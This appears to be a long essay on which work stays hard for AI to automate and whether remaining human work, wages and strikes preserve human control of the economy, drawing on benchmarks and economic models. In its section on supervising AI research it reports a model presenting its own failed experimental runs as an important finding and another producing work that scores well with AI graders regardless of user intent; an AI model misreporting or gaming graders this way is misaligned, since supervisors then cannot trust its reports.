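AI's progress in creative work has depended on whether it could get examples and quick feedback to learn from, not on how difficult the work is for humans. Frey and Osborne thought creative work was hard to automate because people cannot state what makes a work good precisely enough to put it into a program, but AI did not need such a statement. A proof checker can establish whether a proof is valid, tests can establish whether code runs correctly, and image models learned what people like from enormous numbers of existing pictures.

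The evidence on social intelligence is thinner. The best model scores 88 on DistressBench, a Scale Labs test of how well models support people in crisis, but writing a good reply to someone in distress is a small part of what a carer or negotiator does. Even if a machine can provide such help, people may not accept it.

A more useful list would therefore start from four features that have made work hard for machines to learn: skilled handling of objects in messy places, slow or missing feedback, knowledge nobody has written down, and long tasks whose goals change along the way.

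### Handling objects in disorderly places

Of Frey and Osborne's three barriers to automation, perception and manipulation has held up best, though their model underestimated how much it matters in cooks' work. A robot loading a dishwasher in a stranger's kitchen has to find the plate under the frying pan, guess its weight, tighten its grip when the plate slips and cope with a rack that sticks. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but no comparable record exists of the forces that hands apply to plates, so robot makers have to collect most of that data themselves. Trial and error is also slow, and it is expensive when the errors break things. Factories avoid much of this difficulty by making every part arrive in the same position.

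In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a household robot priced at $20,000. A company employee could steer Neo remotely with a headset through chores it had not learned. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried the robot that month, a person steered it throughout, and it still took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. That trial is more than a year old, so it is better evidence of what makes chores hard for robots than of what robots can do today.

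Driverless taxis have come much further. Waymo was already providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in 2025. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) reports that Uber, which depends on human drivers, now warns that robotaxis could mean less work for many of them in the long run, including people who use platform work as a safety net. But the success of driverless taxis is weak evidence about the prospects for kitchen robots, because a kitchen robot has to handle almost everything around it, while a car has to avoid contact and drives on marked roads with published rules.

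AI's inability to do some physical work helps people keep their jobs more than it helps them keep control over those jobs. A system that cannot unblock a drain may still choose the plumber, set the price and schedule the work.

### Slow or missing feedback

Christiano's point that trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly has held up well. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of games whose rules players must work out by acting and watching what happens. R&D World reports that when its makers launched it earlier in 2026, every leading system they tested scored below 1 per cent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

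Scientific research allows a closer comparison, because only some of its judgements can be checked quickly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight unpublished problems in AI research. Each model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model then decided what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

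Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat that baseline, using computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The leading models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so any forecast depends heavily on which measure it uses.

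No quick experiment can establish whether a research proposal deserves a year's work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge such proposals in AI safety, a field that often deals with risks from systems nobody has built yet. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers held with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

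The best model, Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts in 60 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50 per cent. The estimate for human researchers is 77 per cent. Most other models were close to chance, including some of the strongest at general tasks. In November 2026, Sarah Wang tested newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…* and found that two models besides Astra scored near chance.

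With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may be hardly better than chance. The test also measures agreement with experts, so a model loses marks if it avoids a prejudice they share. The human advantage depended partly on discussion, which the models did not have. The researchers' estimated agreement was 53 per cent before they talked to each other and 68 per cent for confident judgements made afterwards. Choosing pairs with a wide gap in scores raised it further.

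Models have similar difficulty choosing what to study in other fields. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. In contrast, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that models' proposals matched the broad directions researchers took but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The study gave six models the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026.

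The two results can both be right, because IdeaTaste scores a model on how closely it matches what humans went on to do. An approach better than anything researchers tried in 2026 would count as a miss. This problem is general to measuring judgement where feedback is slow, because the only available standard is often the opinion of the people whose superiority over AI is being tested.

Slow feedback handicaps humans as well as AI, so people can take only limited comfort from this barrier. A minister choosing a pension policy will not learn for decades whether it worked. Such work stays with humans for technical reasons only if they make these judgments better than machines do, and in many fields nobody has checked whether they do.

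### Knowledge nobody has written down

Much of what experienced workers know isn't written in any manual. A designer can tell that a chart is too crowded, and an office manager knows which deadlines are firm. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge in the 1960s. People usually learn it by working beside someone who has it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own office work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It marked the results by the standard it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Every result would have needed revision or been rejected if a human had submitted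 it.

The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined, than at picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1, for example, was given many graphics in Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered one, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two newer ones in its title, and none met the employee standard.

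AI also has difficulty finding out what a particular person wants. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at filling routine gaps in instructions and at asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to be worse at this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. On HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents notice missing information and ask about it, the best score on the Scale Labs leaderboard is about 80 and GPT-6 Astra's is 65.

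This barrier can disappear one task at a time. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Employers can also turn unwritten knowledge into examples by recording how staff correct an AI's drafts. These corrections improve the current work, but they may also reduce the need for the staff who make them.

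### Long tasks with changing aims

An agent that makes few mistakes per hour can still fail a week-long task, because early mistakes spoil later work. The best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from that time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human expert time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is one half.

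The time-horizon measure includes few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a human eight hours or more. It had timed humans directly on only five of those 31. The upper limit of the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central value. Newer models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or longer, so an exact horizon for them would rest on very few well-measured tasks.

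Outside software, the length of a task alone may not be the main obstacle. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects from fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The humans who did the work took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. A year later the leaders were Opus 5.5 with 21.25 per cent and GPT-6 Astra with 20.83 per cent.

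AI models did no worse on the projects that took people longest, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which analysed three models from earlier in 2026. The models still could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

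Some failures were also hard to detect. One brief asked for a floor plan and renders of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. Detecting this required opening the project in professional software. An automated judge that the Center had calibrated on older models could not do so reliably, and it overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

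AI does much better on OpenAI's GDPval, which compares its output with professionals' work in 44 occupations. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals on about 71 per cent of the tasks; the same model scored 2.5 per cent on the RLI. The score is a year old and newer models have surely passed it, but the gap shows how much results depend on what a test counts as work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on both tests would not mean AI could do whole professions from start to finish, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. The RLI also leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client, during which clients usually change what they want.

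ORGWorld comes closer to that situation by putting models through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Even Fable 5.2 failed about three days in ten, and an employee who failed that often would soon lose the job. Still, the spread between models suggests that the strongest developers are already overcoming this barrier.

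### What the supervisors of AI research still decide

AI research clearly shows the difference between loss of control and penetration, which is the share of a sphere's work that machines do. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes, on early evidence, that AI cannot yet do the whole job.

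Control depends on whether people choose the research programme and can reliably get it carried out, and neither of Anthropic's percentages measures that. The company's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it themselves.

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes how safety research is divided between AI systems and people. AI systems can take over tasks with a numerical score that anyone can verify, such as making a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. Researchers still have to decide which scores are worth improving and why, work out which dangers to guard against, and interpret surprising results. Company leaders decide how much computing each project gets and whether to release a model.

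These are decisions about aims, so people who make them well have more control than people who write code to someone else's specification. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, supervisors have real authority as long as they know more than the machine about which projects are worthwhile. The TASTE results suggest that experts still know more when they judge safety proposals, and a supervisor who approved whatever Fable 5 preferred would give up that advantage.

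AI is less reliable at interpreting results. In one of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models under study too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A supervisor who made every decision personally but read only the summary might have based next month's aims on a faulty setup. Mowshowitz describes a different danger in GPT-6.2 Astra, which is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it matches what the user intended. A supervisor could therefore choose the score that the system optimises and still not get what they wanted.

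AI penetration can therefore rise a long way before supervisors lose control, but as it rises, they base their remaining decisions on fewer observations of their own. Once models can choose research questions as well as experts can, greater skill will no longer protect people's control of that choice, and they will keep it only if they have another reason and another means to do so.

### How long a technical barrier lasts

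Barriers to AI have fallen fastest in digital work with clear goals. The best RLI score rose from 2.5 to 21.25 per cent in a year, which multiplied the odds of success by a little over ten. If the odds grew by the same factor in each of the next two years, the best agent would succeed on about 74 per cent of projects in late 2027 and 97 per cent in late 2028. This is a rough calculation, since part of the past rise came from giving agents better tools and larger budgets, and the remaining projects may be harder. But it would be unwise to assume that most freelance digital work will stay out of AI's reach for more than a few years.

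Barriers that depend on unwritten knowledge or changing aims may last somewhat longer, and they will probably fall in some workplaces before others, as employers collect the examples their systems lack. The Epoch and ORGWorld results, from late 2026, suggest there is still work for people, but each covers only one generation of models. It is much harder to predict when slow feedback will stop being a barrier. More computing cannot make a thirty-year policy produce its results in a week, though models might learn to judge well without waiting for the results, as human experts are supposed to do.

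Physical work is the most likely to take a long time to automate. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020, in one part of Phoenix. Even after engineers work out how to control robots, someone has to build and maintain millions of them. Household robots could spread faster than self-driving cars did, especially if AI speeds up their design, but each one still has to be made from metal in a factory. People may also keep doing some of this work because automating it is unprofitable.

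The main use of a technical barrier is therefore to give people time to build other supports for human control. It is a poor basis for decisions that take longer to play out than the barrier may last. For example, a student who starts training as a radiologist today will need more than a decade to qualify, while the best score on the RLI grew more than eightfold in one year.

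## Would the work left to humans give them control of the economy?

Technical limits on AI may last only a few more years in much digital work. Demand for human work could support human control for longer, because employers may have reason to hire people even for jobs that machines do better. If the economy still needed workers, they might keep the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment. But people can have jobs, and even good pay, in an economy that would run almost as well without them.

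### Why better machines might still leave jobs

The hopeful argument starts from comparative advantage, which economists use to explain why a country that is worse at making everything can still gain from trade. People have a comparative advantage in the work they give up the least to do. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because an hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend on deals.

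The same reasoning applies to AI if compute, the computing capacity that runs it, is scarce. Suppose an AI using a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. If the AI could use the same compute to produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, using it to see a patient would give up $1,000 of value. It is therefore better for the human to see the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value doing so.

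This argument works only if something limits AI without also limiting humans. Compute meets that condition because human brains don't use any, but energy and land don't, since people and data centres both need them. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once there were cars, the urban land and human care that horses took up had more profitable uses. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he said readers could take it as a case for laws that stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need.

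Comparative advantage is also a better guide to who does which work than to what they earn. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that people could have a comparative advantage in some work and still earn too little to buy food. In one simulation in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), even AI that only matches average human competence cuts specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' wages from 2.41 to 1.30, without reducing employment.

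Smith expects the opposite over time. He argues that as AI makes society richer, people will want more of what AI does best, so using it for anything else will become increasingly expensive. Rich people could then happily pay a human doctor $2,000 for an appointment. Whether he is right depends on how much an extra unit of compute is worth once compute is abundant.

### A model of work and compute

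Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works this out for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. In his model, the amount done of each kind of work is

X = L + Q ÷ α,

where L is the human labour spent on it, Q is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. If α is 50, then 100 units of compute do the work of two people. If α is infinite, only people can do the work. AGI makes α finite for every kind of work, including physical work and therapy, though it may still be very large. Restrepo also assumes that total compute grows without limit, and that doubling every kind of work doubles output.

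He then distinguishes two kinds of work:

- *Bottleneck work* must grow without limit if output is to do so, or else an extra unit of it must become infinitely valuable. Producing energy is a likely example.
- *Supplementary work* can stay fixed while output grows without limit, and an extra unit of it never becomes more than moderately valuable. Hospitality may be an example.

Machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people produced energy, for example, their limited number would keep the energy supply from growing while compute expanded everything else. Each extra unit of energy would become more valuable until it was profitable to move some compute into producing it. The price of supplementary work need not rise this far, so people may remain the only ones doing some of it.

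This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which suggests that humans and machines should each specialise. Restrepo replies that in the textbook case of two countries, only one has to specialise fully. If one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs set their prices. Compute is like the large country. People still choose the work in which they save the most compute, but they can't charge more for it than the compute needed to do the same work would cost.

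A small invented economy shows how much this matters. It needs designing and building, and its output is the square root of the product of the two amounts, so it produces nothing if either is missing. It has 100 workers, and one unit of compute can replace one worker in any work that machines can do. There are 10,000 units of compute in the second and third rows of the table.

| What machines can do | Output | Wage per worker | Labour's share of income | Output if all workers stop |
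|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0.5 | 100% | 0 |
| Designing | 1,000 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| Designing and building | 5,050 | 0.5 | 1% | 5,000 |

In the second row, machines design and people build. Compute and labour multiply each other, so a hundredfold increase in compute raises wages tenfold. In the third row, machines can also build. A worker and a unit of compute now do the same job, and output is half the sum of labour and compute. An extra worker adds half a unit of output, however much compute the economy has.

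Restrepo proves that something similar happens whatever the exact recipe for output, as long as it has constant returns. Production in the long run is

Y = A(Q + H) + N.

Here Q is total compute and A is the value of one unit of it. H is the labour of people who compete with machines, measured by the compute it saves. N is the contribution of people whose best work is supplementary work that nobody automates. Wages stay above zero because compute always has some other use, so freeing some of it is worth paying for. A person who frees 50 units earns 50A. People in supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise somebody would replace them.

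The value of a unit of compute settles at A instead of rising forever, because its owners spread new compute over all the bottlenecks. Here the model departs from Smith, because wages stop rising even though output keeps growing. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does the science too, so that technology keeps improving. By the same reasoning, wages would then keep rising, so Smith could still be right that people will earn a lot by today's standards, but their share of the economy's output would keep shrinking.

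Restrepo argues that AGI can't make workers as a group worse off, because they could always withdraw to a zone without it and produce what they did before. But he starts from an economy with no compute, the first row of the table. Today's economy is more like the second row, and moving from there to the third cuts wages by nine-tenths. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection in their *Discussion* of the paper, and note that wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

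How suddenly wages fall depends on what had prevented automation. If the only obstacle was not knowing how to automate a job, a breakthrough ends the premium workers earned because only they could do it. If the method is known but compute is scarce, Restrepo expects wages to change more smoothly, because firms automate the last task only when a worker's wage has reached the cost of the compute that would replace her.

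### How small labour's share could become

The model puts a ceiling on the share of income that goes to wages. Workers together earn at most A times the compute that their labour is worth, and the owners of compute earn A times the machine compute. A therefore cancels out, and labour's share is at most

human compute ÷ (machine compute + human compute).

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, eight billion people could together perform up to 8 × 10^27 operations per second. If machine compute were ten times that total, wages could make up at most about 9 per cent of income, and if it were a thousand times that total, at most about 0.1 per cent.

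Machine compute is still far smaller than this. In January 2026 the world had chips equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the total is about 1.5 × 10^22 operations per second. The ceiling is therefore currently close to 100 per cent, which is too high to rule anything out.

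It could fall quickly, though. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The next table shows what would happen if it kept tripling every year. The table also includes a lower figure for the brain because, according to an investigation Open Philanthropy published in 2020, 10^15 operations per second are more likely than not enough to match it.

| Machine compute relative to human compute | Labour's maximum share | Years from January 2026, brain at 10^18 | Years from January 2026, brain at 10^15 |
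|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 12 | 6 |
| 10 times | 9% | 14 | 8 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 18 | 12 |

A thousandfold error in the estimate for the brain shifts the date by only about six years. The growth rate matters more, and it may not last. Thompson and colleagues note that the performance of ordinary microprocessors improved by 52 per cent a year around the turn of the century but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Once efficiency stops improving, doubling the compute doubles the cost. Thompson and colleagues also cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers could already do, in which people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

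One of their examples is now out of date. They cited a best AI score of 16 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, as a sign that some abilities might take enormous amounts of compute. A year later, GPT-6 Astra did well even on that test's successor.

The ceiling applies only to wages, and only once machines can do all bottleneck work. People who own the compute can also receive income from it. Five American technology companies held 71 per cent of the compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Whether ownership could keep people in control once their work no longer does is a separate question.

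### Wages can fall before machines do everything

Restrepo mostly describes where the economy ends up. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe the transition as a race between automation and capital, which includes machines, buildings and compute. They break work into small tasks and rank them by how much compute each requires. Machines can do every task below a certain threshold, which rises over time.

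Suppose an economy has ten units of capital and one unit of labour, and machines can do 80 per cent of the tasks. If capital and labour are each spread evenly, there are 12.5 units of capital for each automated task and 5 units of labour for each remaining one. Labour is scarcer, so a unit of it earns more than a unit of capital. When machines can do 91 per cent of the tasks, both figures are 11. Above 91 per cent, there are too many people for the work that only people can do, so some go back to tasks that machines can do, and everybody's wage drops to what a unit of capital earns.

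In one of Korinek and Suh's calculations, total wages rise until machines do about four-fifths of the tasks and then fall by about 85 per cent. More capital postpones the fall. With 100 units of capital instead of ten, labour would stay scarce until machines could do 99 per cent of the tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

In their simulations, output and wages both grow for ever, at about the pace of the past century, if machines take over a constant small fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before that point. If machines get there in five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse at first and start to recover around the ninth year, when the economy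 has built enough capital to make labour scarce again.

Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals to their gentlest scenario, wages peak after about ten years and labour is no longer scarce after 25, even though there are always tasks that only people can do. Barnett makes a similar argument about land and energy. Suppose that land receives a tenth of all income, capital three-tenths and labour, including AI, six-tenths. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while the amount of land and the state of technology stay the same, wages fall by half under the standard formula. Barnett thinks that innovation could outpace this effect for many years but not for ever. He estimates that there is about a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a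 two-in-three chance within a century. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

### Physical and other remaining bottlenecks

Restrepo's result requires α to be finite for every bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) drops this assumption for physical work. Moravec's paradox is that perceiving and moving, which people find easy, take far more computation than logic and mathematics, which people find hard. If some essential physical task remained impossible to automate, labour could keep a constant share of income however much compute there was. In Bara's version, output is the product of cognitive and physical work, each with a fixed exponent, and labour's share of income settles at the exponent on physical work. This is the case in the second row of the design-and-build table, extended indefinitely.

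Much of this argument depends on the remaining work being impossible for machines, rather than just very difficult. Bara also gives an example in which physical work needs ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, but a finite amount. Labour's share falls from 100 to 50 per cent after about 11.5 years, when machines take over the cognitive work, and to zero after about 92 years. The example assumes that compute grows by 22 per cent a year. If it tripled every year, as it did in 2025, labour's share would reach zero after about 17 years. Robots take longer to build than that calculation allows, but animals do physical work with finite brains, so it is hard to see why no machine ever could, and a long delay seems more likely than a permanent barrier.

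Compute might be unable to replace some other kinds of work. Thompson and colleagues mention athletes, whose struggle is part of what the audience pays to see. Restrepo argues that few people would refuse a far better machine therapist or doctor for the sake of the human touch. Who is right depends on what people want other people to do for them, but Thompson and colleagues show that growth may not depend on the answer. AI only has to be able to do *some* set of tasks that lets output grow without limit. Such an economy would not need athletes to grow, even if sport remained entirely human.

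*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that people will remain valuable as verifiers of last resort, because unchecked AI work can create liability. It treats this advantage as precarious, since better measurement also lets machines do more of the checking.

### When a strike has force

At the end of his paper, Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in an economy with AGI "we would not be missed". He is concerned with the meaning people find in work, but the point applies equally to their power.

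The last column of the design-and-build table measures that power. A general strike cuts output from 1,000 to zero when machines can only design, but from 5,050 to 5,000 when they can also build. In the second case the builders still do bottleneck work and earn as much as they did before there was any compute, but a strike by every worker lowers output by only 1 per cent. Bottleneck work therefore gives workers leverage only as long as machines can't take it over. In practice this leverage would last somewhat longer than in the model, because the model assumes that compute moves between jobs at once, whereas a hospital whose nurses went on strike would need time to install robots.

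Supplementary work gives people even less leverage over the economy as a whole. Since an extra unit of it never becomes very valuable, losing all of it reduces output by at most a fixed amount. If that amount is 10, a stoppage is serious when output is 100 and barely noticeable when output is 10,000. People in such work may have secure jobs and pleasant lives, but they can't force a government or the owners of compute to change their plans by stopping work.

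People who do the remaining work may still have power in their own field. Hollywood's writers had leverage in their 2023 strike because film production depended on their work, even though the wider economy doesn't depend on film. Such leverage matters to anyone who wants to keep control of a single field, but it too disappears when machines can do the work well enough for employers and their customers don't mind.

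Pay is a poor guide to workers' control of the economy because it reflects what one more worker is worth, while their leverage depends on what would happen if everyone who might join a strike did so. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can collapse even when 5 per cent of tasks still require people. Production would stop without those tasks, but each worker earns little because many others could replace her. A union of all workers could therefore halt the economy, but a strike by only some of them would fail because the rest could fill the vacant jobs.

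High pay can be just as misleading. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, assume that a human keeps a job until machines can do all of its core tasks. If every job has five such tasks and machines can do 99 per cent of all tasks, chosen at random, people still hold about 5 per cent of the jobs. At 99.9 per cent, they hold about 0.5 per cent. Total wages can shrink towards nothing at the same rate as the number of jobs, so that average pay in the remaining jobs stays the same or even rises. People who still had jobs might see no sign that labour was becoming less important to the economy.

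Edhan and Hellman focus mainly on something else workers supply, their savings. Automation requires investment, and part of the money comes from wages, for example through pension funds. They call the point at which automation no longer needs this money "breakaway". Suppose wages make up 40 of every 100 units of income. Workers save a tenth of their wages, or 4 units, and the owners of capital and AI save three-tenths of the other 60, or 18. If maintaining and extending automation costs 20 a year, the owners need some of the workers' savings. If wages fall to 20, the owners save 24 and can cover the cost themselves, provided it has not risen above 24.

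Breakaway can happen while many tasks still require people. It can happen even if further automation lowers output, because automation moves income to those who finance it. Investors can foresee that wages will shrink, so they may start to rely less on workers' savings while these are still useful. Edhan and Hellman don't discuss political power, but their model implies that workers could lose the option of withholding their savings before they lose the option of withholding their work.

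Without leverage, workers might not keep even the pay that Restrepo's model predicts. He assumes that competition makes employers pay workers what their work adds to output. Thompson and colleagues reply that the shareholders of AI companies might gain enough political power to change the rules for distributing income. Workers whom the economy hardly needs could do little to oppose those shareholders except vote.

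### Judges, police and decision-makers

If Restrepo's examples are roughly right, machines would end up doing much of the decision making and policing, while people might still do judicial work. His likely bottlenecks include decision making, policing and national security, along with food, shelter, energy, infrastructure, logistics and science. His likely supplements include arts and crafts, literature, design, customer support and judicial work. He calls the lists illustrative and says the boundary will depend on what people in the future want and need.

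Automating police work could damage human control more than automating any other work. Human officers might refuse a cruel order, and automation would remove that possibility even if the machines kept the peace better and every citizen were richer.

Judges' power depends on others treating their rulings as binding, not on the threat of a strike, so they can control something important even if their work is supplementary. A lorry driver in bottleneck work can stop deliveries without having any say in what the lorries are used for. Leverage from work is mostly a power to block. Workers can use it to bargain for a say over aims, as unions have done, but the work itself doesn't give them one.

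Human courts could still lose much of their importance if the economy grew while the number of judges stayed the same. Suppose 1,000 judges each decide 500 cases a year, which covers every dispute in the country. If the economy and the number of disputes both grow a hundredfold, the same judges decide 1 per cent of disputes, and machines or private arbitrators settle the rest. The judges might keep control of the law by choosing which cases to hear and setting precedents that bind the machines, but they would then depend on police and arbitration systems to follow those precedents.

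Restrepo's category of decision making is too broad to settle who would be in control. It includes the millions of daily choices about stock, prices and routes, which must multiply as the economy grows, and the few choices about what the economy is for, which need not. A parliament doesn't have to pass ten times as many laws to govern an economy ten times as large. People could hand over nearly all the daily choices to AI and still decide what the economy is for.

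But the pressure to hand over the second group would grow. If a machine's choice of policy would raise output by 1 per cent, keeping the human choice costs 1 unit when output is 100 and 10,000 units when output is a million. A rich society could afford to give up 1 per cent for ever, as long as its rivals did not use the resulting advantage against it. Reserving most *work* for people would be far more expensive. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to keep wages growing as fast as possible, and find that the lost output is small at first but eventually reaches almost all of what the economy could have produced.

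They also discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which a society might keep for humans even after machines could do them as well or better. Enough such jobs could keep labour scarce and wages rising. But only a few of them carry authority over other people, and a society that wanted to keep control through its judges and lawmakers would have to reserve those jobs for humans by law or custom, since it would have no economic reason to do so.

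## Which activities do people want done by other people?

Customers sometimes prefer a human even where a machine could do the job. Starbucks increasingly automated its coffee-making to save money, then decided this was a mistake. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with getting customers to stay longer, and the company has been hiring more baristas per café. If this preference is widespread and lasts, it could keep people employed even after AI has overcome its technical limits and the economy can grow without them.

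In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, expects people's preference for human providers to move spending and jobs into the "relational sector". He uses this term for goods and services that are worth more because a human provides them. Examples include live music, handmade furniture, teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality, and he estimates that such fields already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He accepts that labour's share of national income may fall, and claims only that it won't shrink to zero.

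A job can be relational even if machines do most of its tasks. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas gave the example of a doctor whose paperwork, phone calls and other tasks are automated, leaving her only to tell patients their diagnosis and support them. If patients will pay extra for her to do that, her job belongs to the relational sector.

### Demand that grows faster than income

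When machines make something cheap, people spend some of what they save on other things. In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers farmed, and today fewer than 2 per cent do. Americans eat more than they did then but spend a smaller share of their income on food, and workers moved to factories and then to services. Economists describe such changes with the income elasticity of demand, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1 per cent. It is below one for food, and Imas thinks it is well above one for relational goods.

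Suppose a household spends 20 per cent of its income on relational goods, and their income elasticity is 1.2. If its income rises tenfold while prices stay the same, its spending on them rises almost sixteenfold, to 32 per cent of income. AI would have this effect by making automated goods cheaper, so that the same income buys more. Human services would also become more expensive relative to everything else, because an hour of therapy would still take a therapist an hour. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease and usually treat it as a problem. Imas sees it as an advantage, because the money people spend on expensive human services pays the wages of those who provide them.

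The main historical evidence comes from *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2015), which uses postwar data from 39 countries to estimate why workers move between farming, manufacturing and services. Part of the movement is a price effect, in which people change what they buy because relative prices change. The rest is an income effect, in which people change what they buy because they are richer, even if prices stay the same. In the 2019 revision, income effects account for over 75 per cent of the movement the model predicts, the figure Imas cites. The share is over 73 per cent in the 2020 version, and the abstract published in 2021 gives "the bulk" instead of a number. An earlier study by Timo Boppart, which used only American data, found that demand and supply mattered about equally.

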